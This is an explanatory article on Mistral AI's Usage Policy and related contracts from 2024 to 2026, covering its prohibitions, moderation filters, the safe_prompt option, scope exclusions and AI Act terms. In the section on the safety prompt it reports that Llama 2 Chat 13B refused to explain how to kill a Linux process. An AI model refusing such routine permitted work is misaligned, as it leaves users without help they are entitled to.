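# Mistral AI's Usage Policy: what it prohibits and how it changed, 2024–2025

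## Mistral AI and its rules of use before 2025

Mistral AI is an artificial intelligence company based in Paris. According to Built In's *Mistral AI*, former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it, it launched in 2023, and it builds both open source and commercial models. People can use the models in several ways. Le Chat is a chat assistant that Mistral opened to beta users in February 2024. By November, Mistral AI's *Mistral has entered the chat* (2024) was describing it as a free work assistant. It has been called Vibe since June 2026. Developers use La Plateforme to fine-tune models, build agents, and call the models from their own software through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Cloud companies resell some of the models on their own infrastructure. Mistral also publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download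 and run without Mistral's servers.

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) lists what people may not do with the company's hosted products. The version of 28 November 2025 has ten prohibitions, from illegal activity to unqualified professional advice, and does not cover the open-weight models. Mistral seems to have had no such document in its first two years. Its rules were in several contracts instead, and the fullest text available from 2024 is the contract for people who bought the models through a cloud provider.

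### How a usage policy binds users

Most developers call such a document an acceptable use policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers. Each policy lists content that users may not generate and purposes for which they may not use a model. Developers give the list legal force by putting it into a contract, either the terms of service or the model's copyright license. They can then punish a breach, for instance by limiting a user's queries or banning the account.

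A usage policy differs from a model card, the information sheet that developers publish with a model. A card may name uses that are out of scope, but it is not an enforceable contract. A usage policy also differs from what Klyman calls a model behavior policy, which governs what the model itself will do, for example through training it to refuse certain requests. Because a usage policy governs the person using the model, a user who makes a forbidden request is in breach even if the model answers it.

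Mistral AI's *Conditions Générales de Service* (2025), the French text of its Terms of Service from February 2025, makes the Usage Policy binding on users. A user accepts the terms by clicking "J'accepte" or simply by using a service. Mistral grants the right to use its services on condition that the user complies with the terms, the law and the company's policies, including the Usage Policy. Breaking the policy is therefore a breach of contract, for which Mistral may suspend or close the account. The user must also cover Mistral's losses if a third party brings a claim over use that violated the policy. A later clause makes the Usage Policy part of the entire agreement between the two sides.

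### Where the rules sat in 2024

Klyman's table of policies, last updated on 18 April 2024, lists Mistral among the developers whose rules were part of their terms of service, with no standalone policy. He found Mistral's rules in sections 8 and 9 of the Terms of Use, which covered the obligations of the user and of Mistral, and in section 4.3 of the separate Le Chat Terms of Service, titled "Chat Moderation Policy".

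These rules were fairly detailed. Klyman sorted the prohibitions of all 30 developers into 127 categories and found 38 of them in Mistral's text. Developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5, and only two of them, Stability AI and Meta, had more than Mistral, with 44 each. Anthropic, whose models are closed, had 69. Klyman counted a category only where a policy's wording was nearly identical to his label, so the count measures how much a policy spells out, which is not quite the same as how strict it is. All 30 policies also had a general ban on unlawful content, which can cover much that they don't list.

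In his comparison, Mistral was one of seven developers that explicitly banned weapons-related content and one of only four that banned content about eating disorders. It was more permissive than some on sexual content, prohibiting only material related to prostitution or sexual violence. It did not explicitly ban using its models' output to train other models.

Mistral also appears in Klyman's other table, which lists developers that released a model with no acceptable use policy, for Mixtral 8x7B. Mistral published that model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that doesn't restrict use. The 38 prohibitions applied to the API, so someone who downloaded Mixtral and ran it on their own hardware had not agreed to any of them.

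A non-exhaustive search found no dated copies of the 2023–2024 API and Le Chat terms. Klyman's coding is the best available evidence of what those terms contained, but it gives only categories, without the text of individual clauses.

### The terms for cloud customers

One contract from the period, Mistral AI's *Terms of service* for customers who used its models through a cloud provider, is available in full. The text is undated, but a stored copy dates from October 2024. Under its terms, the model runs on the provider's infrastructure, the provider handles billing and support, and Mistral has no access to the customer's data unless the customer grants it to solve a technical problem.

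The customer's duties under these terms were broad and few:

- not to use the services for illicit or unlawful purposes, or to harm third parties or Mistral;
- not to infringe the rights of others, including intellectual property and privacy rights, and to use only prompts to which the customer held the necessary rights;
- not to present output as the work of a human when a model had generated it;
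- to give anyone who saw the output a disclaimer that it might be inaccurate, and to encourage them to check important information.

Customers also had to assess output before using or sharing it. They could not rely on it as their only source of truth or as a replacement for professional guidance. They also could not encourage or help anyone else to do what the terms prohibited.

The terms did not list forbidden subjects or mention weapons, hate speech, self-harm or child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by name. The bans on illicit use and on harming third parties would cover much of this, but the terms gave customers very little guidance on whether a lawful but unpleasant use was acceptable. Mistral AI was far more specific about protecting its own property. Where a customer received the weights of a model that Mistral had not made public, the contract restricted access to authorized employees,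 required notice of a security incident within 24 hours, and provided for an independent expert to trace any leaked copy by means such as a watermark.

If a customer broke the terms, Mistral could require the cloud provider to suspend access. Either side could end the contract if the other committed a serious breach and failed to fix it within 30 days. Misuse of the services counted as a serious breach. Mistral could not ordinarily see the prompts or the output, so it would presumably have learned of misuse from someone else, such as the provider or a person harmed by it.

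In the scope paragraph of its terms for cloud customers, Mistral AI listed the documents that did not apply to these customers: the Terms of Use, the API Terms of Service, the Le Chat Terms of Service and the Data Processing Agreement. The list did not include a Usage Policy, and no other clause incorporated one. Because the terms were the entire agreement between the parties, a separate policy on Mistral's website would not have bound them.

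### Switching moderation off

Mistral AI's cloud terms defined "Filters" as automatic mechanisms, "such as moderation prompts", that screen or remove offensive, inappropriate or illicit content from a model's output. Mistral agreed to make commercially reasonable efforts to keep such content out. Customers could turn the filters off, but Mistral then no longer warranted that the output would be inoffensive or lawful. Those customers were solely responsible for the use of the output, and the ban on illicit or harmful use still applied.

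On a close reading, customers who switched the filters off lost only the benefit of a promise to make reasonable efforts. Even with the filters on, they were "solely responsible" for their use of prompts and outputs, Mistral supplied the services "as is", and they had agreed not to assume that output was safe and inoffensive in every circumstance. The clause on switching off the filters probably mattered more as a permission. The same contract forbade customers to circumvent a model's intended limitations, so without the clause a customer might have wondered whether removing moderation was a breach.

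Mistral AI kept this approach in its February 2025 Terms of Service, which stated that it applied output filters to some services and that users who deactivated them were solely responsible for the resulting output. The terms also prohibited users from bypassing its moderation mechanisms, so users could turn off filters only where Mistral provided a setting to do so.

API users could add a safety prompt to a request by setting the safe_prompt option to true. It was off by default. *Mistral 7B*, the October 2023 paper on the company's model of that name, introduced the prompt, a short set of instructions placed before the user's message. The wording is on the *Safe Prompt* page of Mistral AI's developer documentation. It begins with "Always assist with care, respect, and truth", followed by instructions to be useful but secure, to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content, and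 to promote fairness and positivity.

*Mistral 7B* (2023) reports that, with the safety prompt, the model declined 100% of a set of harmful questions. The prompt slightly lowered the model's average score on MT-Bench, a test that rates chat answers out of ten, from 6.84 to 6.58. With the prompt that Meta had written for its Llama 2 models, the average was 6.38. As an example of excessive caution, the paper reports that Llama 2 Chat 13B refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine computing task, while Mistral 7B answered correctly, each with its own safety prompt on.

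Mistral AI later made a similar claim for its models generally, reporting that they refused every adversarial prompt in a set supplied by the community. The page does not give the number of prompts. A perfect score on a fixed set is also weak evidence of how well the instruction works against someone who keeps rewording a refused request.

The larger limitation was that developers controlled the option. Mistral offered the prompt for "front-facing" applications, meaning products released to the public, where it could help a developer whose users might misbehave. But a developer who wanted harmful output would leave it off. The prompt was also too general to implement any particular list of prohibitions. Mistral has since deprecated it in favor of a tool that lets developers choose moderation categories and thresholds.

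The same documentation page has a sample prompt for using a Mistral model as a moderator. One of the prompt's categories groups together weapons development, "military and warfare", and the management or operation of critical infrastructure in energy, transportation and water. The Usage Policy contains the same grouping almost word for word, but the documentation page is undated, so it is hard to tell which text came first. Part of the wording was in circulation earlier. Klyman notes that OpenAI reportedly deleted a line on "military and warfare" from its own policy in January 2024.

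Le Chat had mild moderation from the start. In its launch announcement, *Le Chat* (2024), Mistral AI said it wanted its models to be "as little opinionated as possible" and described a mechanism that warned users, in a "non-invasive way", when a conversation was heading toward sensitive or controversial content. By November 2024, Le Chat used a moderation classifier, which Mistral AI opened to other developers that month through its *Mistral Moderation API* (2024).

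### When the separate policy appeared

The earliest known text of a standalone Usage Policy is in French, at the end of the 27-page file that contains the Terms of Service of February 2025. In the policy's heading, Mistral AI states that this version was in force on "6 février 2024". This date is puzzling because the general terms and the four sets of Additional Terms that precede the policy are dated 6 February 2025, and the electronic signature certificate is dated 8 February 2025.

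The policy's first lines are evidence against the earlier date, 6 February 2024. They apply the policy to services accessible on Mistral's platform "such as" Le Chat and La Plateforme, but Mistral AI did not publicly announce Le Chat until 26 February. A contemporary news agency report, The Star's *French AI firm Mistral launches first chatbot* (2024), confirms that Le Chat was the company's first chatbot and that early customers would test it before a wider release.

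The launch date alone does not settle the matter, because Mistral could have written its rules before the launch, or added Le Chat to an older policy and forgotten to change the heading. Klyman's table makes both explanations less likely. Ten weeks after the supposed date, he recorded Mistral's rules as part of its terms of service, and the text he coded banned eating-disorder content, which the French policy does not. He could have missed a separate page, since he stopped looking once he found content restrictions in a developer's terms. But in the Le Chat announcement, Mistral also referred readers to the Terms of Service for its approach to moderation, and the cloud terms, as late as the October 2024 copy, do not mention a Usage Policy among the company's documents.

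The heading is almost certainly a misprint for 2025. The earliest date on which a separate Usage Policy is known to have been in force is therefore 6 February 2025, although Mistral may have published an earlier version after April 2024.

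## The Usage Policy of February 2025, clause by clause

The February 2025 policy fills the last four pages of Mistral AI's French terms, under a heading that gives its year as 2024 by mistake. It took effect with the terms on 6 February 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral adds major updates to its AI assistant* (2025) reported that on the same day Mistral released Le Chat's apps for iOS and Android and gave the assistant a better image generator.

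A non-exhaustive search found no English copy from February. The closest is the English policy that Mistral AI brought into force on 28 November 2025. It has the same ten prohibitions in the same order and mostly reads like a translation of the French. Where the two differ, it is hard to know whether Mistral changed the rule or translated it loosely.

The February policy covers every service on Mistral's platform, all users from individuals to companies, and all content that they generate, share or access there. A developer building on the API has the same list of prohibitions as someone chatting at home. The list is conventional and includes the five subjects that Klyman found banned most often in 2024. Of 30 policies, 26 explicitly banned misinformation and 26 banned harassment, while privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children were each banned in 21. Mistral's clauses are short,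 though, and several are broader or narrower than the company probably intended.

### The three principles

The Usage Policy opens with three principles for how Mistral AI builds and offers its services. One is that technology should be as neutral as possible. Another is to reduce the risk of abuse while trusting people to choose controls that suit their needs. The last is transparency, by which Mistral means giving everyone access to generative AI and being open about its models, its policies and how it applies them.

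Mistral AI calls the principle about controls "Empower people" in English and "Responsabiliser les individus" in French. The French is closer to "give people responsibility" and describes the contract better. For example, users who switch off Mistral's output filters become solely responsible for the output.

The principles don't give users any rights or duties. At most they help with reading a vague clause, since a company that wants to be neutral presumably didn't mean to ban more than it had to. They are also hard to reconcile with parts of the list, since banning genocide denial means taking a side, even if it's the side most people would want. Mistral's transparency is also incomplete. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, in which the Stanford research center CRFM scores the company's disclosures, found no information on which behaviors its models permit, restrict or prohibit. So although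 the policy lists what users must not ask for, they have to test Le Chat to find out what it will refuse.

### Illegal activities

Users must obey the law. They may not use the services to carry out, encourage, promote, offer or solicit anything illegal, and Mistral AI may report them to the authorities if they do. It gives three examples of content that users may not generate:

- content that promotes or helps with drug trafficking, or that explains how to get or use illegal substances;
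- content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm, such as weapons development, "military and warfare", and managing or operating critical infrastructure in energy, transportation and water;
- content that exploits people or makes it possible to exploit them, for instance through human trafficking or sexual services.

The example about physical harm does not fit its heading, because much of what it names is lawful. Licensed manufacturers develop weapons, and armies and water utilities operate legally. AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) reported that Mistral itself has defense customers. The words "related to" widen the ban further. Read literally, they would prohibit a student from summarizing the Battle of Verdun and an engineer at a water company from drafting a maintenance schedule.

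Mistral introduces the list with "for example", straight after a ban on illegal activity, so perhaps each item covers only the illegal cases, such as building a bomb. This narrower reading fits the heading and wouldn't apply to the student or the engineer. But the words about critical infrastructure would then cover almost nothing, since managing a power grid is hardly ever a crime, and sabotaging one is not "managing or operating" it. Mistral may have been worried about customers letting a model control dangerous equipment, but it didn't write that down.

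French law, which governs the contract for everyone outside the United States, would help a user who argued for the narrower reading. Article 1190 of the French Civil Code resolves doubts in a standard-form contract against the party that proposed it. Even so, a utility planning to connect a Mistral model to its pumps would be wise to ask Mistral first.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* mostly avoids the problem by naming harmful acts. Its section on critical infrastructure bans destroying, disrupting or breaking into critical systems. If a model's output controls industrial equipment without human approval and a fault could injure someone, the policy requires that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it. The policy is clearly stricter on weapons than the narrow reading of Mistral's clause, because it bans designing, producing or testing them whether or not the work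 is legal.

The drugs example has a similar but smaller flaw. Advice on avoiding an overdose is information on using an illegal substance, and Mistral makes no exception for health or education.

### Sexual content

Mistral AI has a zero-tolerance rule on child sexual abuse content. Users may not generate it or try to. Mistral promises to report all actual and suspected cases to the authorities and to delete the account immediately. For breaches of the other rules, it says only that it may suspend or close the account.

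The French version of the clause on child abuse uses the phrase "contenus relatifs à l'abus sexuel de mineurs" (content relating to the sexual abuse of minors), which taken literally includes a leaflet teaching parents to spot the signs of abuse. The English version uses "CSAM", a narrower term for the abusive material itself, which is almost certainly what Mistral meant. Neither version mentions fiction, drawings or role-play, or gives an age below which a person counts as a minor. Anthropic sets the age at 18 in every country and explicitly includes fictional settings and role-play. It also bans grooming and sextortion, which Mistral covers only under its general ban on illegal activity.

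A single sentence prohibits users from generating intimate images of people without the explicit consent of everyone concerned. The clause does not prohibit such images when everyone has consented. Mistral does not define "intimate" or explain how a user would show that someone had agreed. The clause covers only images, so a sexual story about a real colleague would have to fall under the rules on harassment or privacy.

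None of the ten prohibitions covers pornography as such, and explicit content about an invented person involves nobody whose consent could be required. This continues the fairly permissive approach that Klyman recorded in 2024. Anthropic's policy bans sexually explicit content even when everyone depicted consents. Le Chat may still refuse to make explicit images that Mistral's policy allows.

### Hate, violence and self-harm

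Users may not promote hate, discrimination or harassment through the services. Mistral AI applies this to content that promotes, incites, glorifies or celebrates:

- hatred or discrimination over race, sex, ethnic origin, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste;
- historical revisionism or denial, especially about documented events such as the Holocaust and other genocides;
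- harassment of a person or any other target;
- other people's suffering or humiliation.

Because of those four verbs, a teacher can still ask Le Chat what Holocaust deniers claim and why they are wrong, since the answer wouldn't promote denial. "Revisionism" is ambiguous in English, where it also describes the ordinary work of historians who revise an accepted account. In French it is much more strongly associated with Holocaust denial. Mistral's Terms of Service also list the denial of crimes against humanity as "manifestly illegal" content, which suggests that the policy targets denial of atrocities and would allow a new theory about the fall of Rome.

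The item on humiliation is harder to limit, because a comic speech for a colleague's leaving party may well celebrate his humiliation, and he may enjoy it. The list of characteristics also omits age and gender identity, though the English version has "gender" where the French has "sexe".

Mistral bans activity or content that promotes, incites, threatens or glorifies violence. Its examples are threats of physical harm and the glorification of violent acts or terrorism. A news summary of an attack would be fine. A thriller is less clear, because its villain may threaten people and Mistral makes no exception for fiction. The sensible reading is that the rule concerns threats against real people, but the policy doesn't say so.

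The self-harm clause prohibits content that promotes or encourages self-harm or suicide, or gives instructions for either. Mistral's examples are graphic depictions of self-harm, detailed descriptions of methods, and encouraging other people to hurt themselves. The first example is broader than the clause, since a painting or a scene in a novel can be graphic without encouraging anyone. Users may talk to Le Chat about suicidal feelings but may not ask it for a method, even if they are the ones in danger, and Mistral has no separate provision for them. Anthropic's equivalent rule also covers people who ask for methods.

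### Fraud, misinformation and privacy

Mistral AI bans every kind of fraud and scam. The examples in the French version are phishing, financial scams, "usurpation d'identité" (the usual French term for identity theft) and distorting facts and data for fraudulent purposes. In the English version, the third example is "impersonation", which could also describe a parody of a politician. The fourth is misrepresenting facts and data, without the words "for fraudulent purposes". The heading still limits it to fraud, but someone who read only the example could think that a misleading chart was a breach. Anthropic bans impersonating real people in order to mislead and expressly allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

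The next clause is headed "Désinformation" in French and "Misinformation" in English. The usual distinction is that disinformation is deliberate and misinformation need not be, so the French heading fits the rule better. Users may not generate content that is "deliberately misleading, false, or intended to deceive others". Mistral gives these examples:

- spreading false information about current events, health or science, or false information that damages a civic or political process;
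- promoting conspiracy theories that could harm others;
- disinformation aimed at protected groups.

The clause's scope depends on whether "deliberately" applies to "false" as well as to "misleading". If it does not, anything untrue is a breach, including a short story or a model error that the user didn't notice. The French heading and common sense both suggest that the falsehood must be deliberate. Users who publish a model's mistakes in good faith are probably safe under this clause, although the Terms of Service make them responsible for checking that output is accurate. The terms also forbid users to present generated output as human work, a deception that the Usage Policy doesn't mention.

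The privacy clause is a single sentence that prohibits users from generating content that violates other people's privacy. It gives no examples. The rule is easy to apply to a fake medical history of a neighbor, but it offers much less guidance to someone writing a biography of a living politician or to a manager who wants a summary of staff emails. Because the clause covers what users generate, pasting a friend's private messages into Le Chat is not obviously a breach.

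Other parts of the contract partly fill that gap. Users must have the rights and permissions they need for anything they enter. Those who process personal data for work must also give the people concerned the legally required information and obtain any necessary consent. Anthropic covers much more of this in its usage policy itself, which bans collecting health, biometric or non-public contact data without permission, has a separate section on surveillance, and makes exceptions for activities such as journalism.

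### Professional advice: a nurse's question

The last prohibition is the hardest to apply. Users may not use the services to provide professional advice "without proper qualification". Mistral AI's examples cover three fields:

- investment advice, financial planning or any other financial guidance;
- legal advice, interpretations of the law or recommendations on legal action;
- medical diagnoses, suggestions for treatment or any other advice about health.

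Suppose a nurse has a patient whose leg ulcer is not healing, and she asks Le Chat which treatments to consider. Le Chat's terms allow this in principle, since they permit personal use and use for internal professional needs. Mistral AI's help page, *What is le Chat and how do I use it*, also presents it as an assistant for both professional and personal life. But it is harder to determine whose qualification counts.

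If the qualification has to be the user's, the nurse has done nothing wrong by asking, because she has not yet advised anyone. When she tells the patient what to do, she is giving advice and needs to be qualified to give it. She is probably qualified to advise on dressings, but whether she can advise a change of antibiotics may depend on her license and the country she works in. Mistral does not mention licenses, specialties or countries. ConductAtlas' *Professional Advice Prohibition*, a machine-written analysis by a service that tracks companies' terms, also interprets the qualification as the user's and notes that Mistral leaves it undefined.

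The words "without proper qualification" very likely refer to the user's qualification. The policy binds users, and the French sentence addresses them directly ("Vous ne devez pas"). If the words referred to the tool's qualification, the nurse would be in breach as soon as Le Chat suggested a treatment. They would also be pointless, since a chatbot has no professional license, and Mistral could simply have banned professional advice. The examples do give this second reading a little support, because "offering medical diagnoses" fairly describes what a chatbot does when someone types in their symptoms.

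Under this reading, the clause also doesn't cover most ordinary health questions. A man who asks whether he can take ibuprofen with a cold remedy is receiving advice, so the clause does not apply to him. It might apply if he passed the answer on to his wife, because he has no medical training and the health examples end with "any other" advice. It might also apply to a blogger who drafts a post about sleeping better, for the same reason. Mistral probably doesn't want to ban either.

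The clause leaves a more serious gap for software built on the API. A company that offers the public a symptom checker is certainly providing advice, but it is unclear from the clause whether employing a doctor is enough or whether a doctor must approve every answer.

Anthropic answers most of these questions. Before anyone delivers medical, legal or financial advice that an individual might rely on, a qualified person must review it, and the recipient must be told that AI helped produce it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to judge the output in that field, plus a license where the law requires one. General information, wellness content and internal research are exempt. The nurse could therefore do her research without review or disclosure. To pass on a treatment recommendation from the model, she would have to be qualified to review it and would have to tell the patient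 that AI helped produce it.

### What the policy leaves out

The February and November 2025 versions of Mistral's policy have no rule on high-risk automated decisions, such as using a model to reject loan applications or rank job candidates with little human review. The extracts from the 11 June 2026 version in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* don't contain one either. The nearest clauses, on critical infrastructure and professional advice, don't cover an employer who sorts résumés through the API. The discrimination clause is also a poor fit, because it concerns promoting discrimination, and a biased ranking doesn't promote it. The employer would still have to obey the law, and Mistral AI covers responsibilities under AI laws in separate Additional Terms.

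These decisions are a main subject of Anthropic's policy. It requires qualified human review and disclosure for decisions on credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and public benefits, though some decisions wholly in the person's favor are exempt from the review. It bans using Anthropic's models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice. This is probably the largest substantive difference between the two policies.

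The February text does not mention malware or hacking either. Its ban on illegal activity covers most such uses, and Mistral later added a specific clause.

The only protection for minors in the policy itself is the clause on sexual abuse. The rest is in the Terms of Service. Users must be at least 13, and a minor who creates an account needs permission from a parent or guardian. Mistral deletes accounts that break these conditions, as its help page *Can children use Mistral products and services* also states. Users also may not send Mistral the personal information of children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, and may not let minors use the services without a parent's agreement. The age clause does not provide for checking users' ages.

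In February 2025, two more general bans appeared only in the Terms of Service. Users may not violate other people's rights, for instance by intentionally generating output that infringes them, and they may not bypass Mistral's moderation. By 2026, Mistral had added a ban on circumventing safety filters to the Usage Policy, according to ConductAtlas. Where a ban appears makes little practical difference to account holders, because Mistral can suspend them for breaching either document. But someone who read only the Usage Policy in February 2025 would not have learned that trying to bypass Le Chat's filters was prohibited.

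## How the wording and scope changed after February 2025

Mistral AI's English policy, which took effect on 28 November 2025, keeps the ten prohibitions but contains two passages that are not in the French text of February. One adds the infringement of others' rights to the examples of illegal activity. The other excludes products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, as well as open-source models and products, from the policy. The exclusions are the more important change because they determine whether any of the prohibitions apply.

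### Revision or translation

Comparing the February policy in French with the November policy in English makes the changes look larger than they were. For example, Mistral promised in the French version to delete an account "immédiatement" (immediately) over child sexual abuse content, and the English version lacks that word. Mistral also promised in French to act on users' reports "dans les meilleurs délais" (as soon as possible), and in English to "investigate promptly".

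Mistral later rewrote its promise about reports, which since 11 June 2026 has been to "take the necessary measures as soon as possible", according to ConductAtlas. The new wording closely translates the French text from February 2025, so Mistral was probably just aligning the two language versions, although ConductAtlas describes the wording as broader. Other small differences between the February and November texts may also be accidental.

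The two new passages are almost certainly real revisions, because each introduces a subject that the French text doesn't mention, and a translator is unlikely to have skipped both.

The texts place these revisions between 6 February and 28 November 2025. The policy may have covered infringement by September. Mistral AI's *Warunki świadczenia usług* (2025), the Polish Terms of Service in force from 15 September, states at the top that users may not generate content that is unlawful or violates other people's rights, and refers them to the Usage Policy for details. However, "details" could refer only to the unlawful content.

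In February, any user whose breach of the policy led to a claim by a third party had to cover Mistral's losses. The Polish terms limit this duty to people using the products for business.

Mistral's online Legal Center now has a "Versions" control, which appears in a copy of the page stored by ConductAtlas. A non-exhaustive search found no earlier text of the policy through it.

### Infringement and the Code of Practice

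The new example covers any violation of another person's rights, including intellectual property rights. The similar ban in the Terms of Service gave intentional infringement as its example, but Mistral AI left out "intentionally" when it added the rule to the policy. Under the literal wording, a baker would break the policy if she asked Le Chat for a logo and it generated one that closely resembled a trademark she had never seen.

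Mistral may have added the new clause because of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and Mistral signed. Under its copyright chapter, signatories commit to prohibiting copyright-infringing uses of their models in an acceptable use policy, terms and conditions, or an equivalent document. For open-source models, they commit to alerting users in the documentation that such uses are prohibited.

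The timing fits, but the link is an inference, since Mistral's policy does not mention the code. One reason to doubt it is that a ban in the terms and conditions is enough under the code, and Mistral already had one there in February. The new clause also covers much more than copyright. Mistral may have wanted to meet the commitment more visibly, or may simply have copied a useful rule from its terms into the policy.

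### Where the policy applies

In February, Mistral applied the policy to services accessible on its platform. This wording arguably already excluded the partner clouds, and Mistral had a separate contract for those clouds' customers in 2024. People who downloaded an open model such as Mixtral had never agreed to the policy. For both groups, the November exclusions mostly put existing practice in writing. They probably mattered more to companies that run Mistral's commercial models on their own servers, because it was less clear whether those models were "services" on Mistral's platform.

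Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), which took effect the same day as the revised policy, follow the same division. Business customers must comply with the Usage Policy when they use products on Mistral's infrastructure. The terms for products on customer infrastructure did not require this at that point. Consumers accept the policy along with their main contract, either Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* or Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union*.

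Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) sets out separate restrictions for customers of partner clouds. They may not break the law, violate other people's rights, bypass moderation, send personal information about young children, or use the products in a way that violates "any of our policies". That phrase probably doesn't apply the Usage Policy to these customers, because the policy excludes use on partner infrastructure.

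Suppose someone asks a Mistral model for a post falsely claiming that a flu vaccine causes infertility. The Usage Policy prohibits this as misinformation, but whether the policy applies depends on where the model runs:

| Where the person makes the request | Does the Usage Policy apply? | What binds the person |
|---|---|---|
| Le Chat (now Vibe) | Yes | Consumer or commercial terms, plus the Usage Policy |
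| Mistral's API | Yes | The terms for the account, plus the Usage Policy |
| A partner cloud | No, except for audio | Partner-served deployment terms and the cloud provider's own terms |
| Downloaded open weights | No | The model's license |

Mistral's terms do not expressly ban the post if the person uses the model through a partner cloud, though the cloud provider's terms might. If the person runs downloaded weights, only the license and the law limit what they can ask for. ConductAtlas points out that a company running the models on its own servers therefore has to write and enforce its own rules for staff.

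The API row is less certain for individual developers than for companies. ConductAtlas reports that Mistral changed the rules on API access in its consumer terms on 5 August 2026, so individual developers may need to check which contract covers their account.

### Voice cloning and the Medium 3.5 model card

In March 2026, Mistral AI added a clause to its terms for customer infrastructure requiring anyone who uses its audio products, including voice cloning, to comply with the Usage Policy. The November 2025 version had no such clause. The partner terms of May 2026 contain the same requirement, so the table lists audio as an exception.

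The policy now contradicts these contracts because it excludes the infrastructure on which customers have promised to follow it. The promise should prevail, since customers can agree to rules that would not otherwise apply, and Mistral also wrote the main prohibitions into the audio clause itself. Customers may not clone a voice without explicit consent, impersonate others, or use the products for fraud, misinformation or harassing content. They must also disclose that audio is AI-generated where the law requires it. So a company doesn't break Mistral's misinformation rule by generating the vaccine post as text on its own servers, but it does if it has a Mistral model read the post aloud.

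ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Use Categories* quotes a statement from the Mistral Medium 3.5 model card in July 2026 that Mistral "strictly prohibits" using its models and products for certain purposes. The excerpt, which omits some words, lists malicious code, disinformation, content that facilitates violence or the exploitation of minors, and the development of weapons. But the model's weights are public, under a license that ConductAtlas describes as modified.

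Someone who downloads Medium 3.5 could thus see a list of prohibited uses on the model card but not be covered by the Usage Policy. ConductAtlas suggests that the restrictions apply to downloaded copies through the terms the card refers to, but this is doubtful. Even if a modified license means that the model isn't "open-source" in the policy's sense, the policy also excludes products on a customer's own infrastructure.

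The model card's list of prohibited uses would bind downloaders only if the license made it a condition, because a model card is not a contract. Otherwise the list is closer to a warning. Mistral may have since removed it, because ConductAtlas's later summary of the card does not mention prohibited uses, though a short summary could easily have left them out. The license is also the document to check for Large 4, whose weights Mistral released in October 2026.

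### The military clause and Mistral's defense work

Mistral kept the words "weapons development, military and warfare" in November, although it was already working with the defense industry. On 10 February 2025, four days after the French policy took effect, Mistral and Helsing, a German maker of military drones and software, announced a partnership to develop AI for defense. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its forces and agencies access to Mistral's models.

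This work could be consistent with the policy for several reasons. If the clause covers only illegal activities, as its heading suggests, it does not affect a lawful army. If it covers all military work, the policy's scope still excludes a ministry that runs the models on its own servers. Mistral can also negotiate separate terms. Under its February contract, the standard documents are the whole agreement unless the two sides agree otherwise in writing.

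The exclusions are probably the most useful of these for Mistral, since armed forces have good reasons to keep their data on their own systems. They also have the odd result that, on the broad reading, an officer breaks the policy by asking the public version of Le Chat to summarize a training manual, but not by doing the same on the ministry's own installation.

According to the headline of AFP's 2026 report on Mistral's defense customers, the company would not interfere if they used its AI. This helps explain how Mistral sees its role after a sale, but not why it tells everyone else that military content is off limits. The Medium 3.5 card is harder to reconcile with the partnership, because its ban on weapons development covers Mistral's "models and products" without an exception for customer infrastructure. Mistral presumably wrote the card for the general public and deals with defense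 companies by contract.

### Who answers under the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider" of an AI model or system, roughly the organization that develops it and supplies it under its own name. The Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses people's credit or serves as a safety component in a water supply.

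In its Additional Terms, Mistral AI accepts the role of provider for its own models and systems but not for anything a customer builds with them. It also states that it provides no high-risk systems under the agreement. An employer who uses the API to build a tool for ranking résumés would therefore have to meet the high-risk rules for that tool. Mistral still has its own duties under the law, but the contract does not make it responsible for the employer's.

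Mistral promises customers some help with complying. It publishes a list of the products that the law covers, with the classification it gives each one, and documents what the models can and cannot do. It will normally provide any further information a customer needs to comply within 14 days of a sufficiently precise request, subject to its trade secrets. If a customer has turned one of Mistral's systems into a high-risk one, Mistral will also provide reasonable information for the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass.

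Mistral evidently expects some customers to build high-risk systems, a category that includes safety components for water and power networks. It would be strange for Mistral to offer help with these components and also prohibit all of them in the Usage Policy. This favors the narrower reading of the critical infrastructure clause, but not conclusively, because the terms also cover many other kinds of high-risk system.

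Customers have extra duties when they use a general-purpose model with "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers that the most capable models could pose. They must cooperate with safety measures, give Mistral relevant information and report any serious incident to the company within 48 hours. They may not report an incident involving a Mistral product to a regulator themselves unless the law requires it. Mistral can withdraw a model if it reasonably decides that the systemic risk has become unacceptable.

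Unlike the Usage Policy, these terms also apply when the models run on servers that Mistral AI doesn't operate. Mistral AI incorporated them into its contract for customer infrastructure in March 2026, and the partner terms incorporate them too. A bank that runs a Mistral model in its own data center is therefore bound by the terms on AI laws but not by the policy's rule on misinformation.

### The security clause of 2026

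By 30 April 2026, Mistral had added a prohibition on attacking computer systems, which ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and AI Safety Filter Circumvention* quotes from a copy captured that day. Users may not compromise, or try to compromise, the security of Mistral, its products or "any other third party". This includes "creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities". Users also may not try to get around "security protections and AI safety filters".

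ConductAtlas first captured the policy on 29 April, and its summary of that copy already mentions security violations. Mistral must therefore have added the clause after 28 November 2025 and no later than 29 April 2026. ConductAtlas's pages are partly machine-written and not always consistent. One lists no recorded changes to the policy, although the service has published records of three. Its direct quotations from stored copies are better evidence than its summaries.

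The Terms of Service already banned bypassing moderation and testing Mistral's own services for vulnerabilities, so the clause mainly adds protection for other people's systems. The ban on illegal activity already covered most attacks on those systems, but the new wording also seems to cover some legitimate work.

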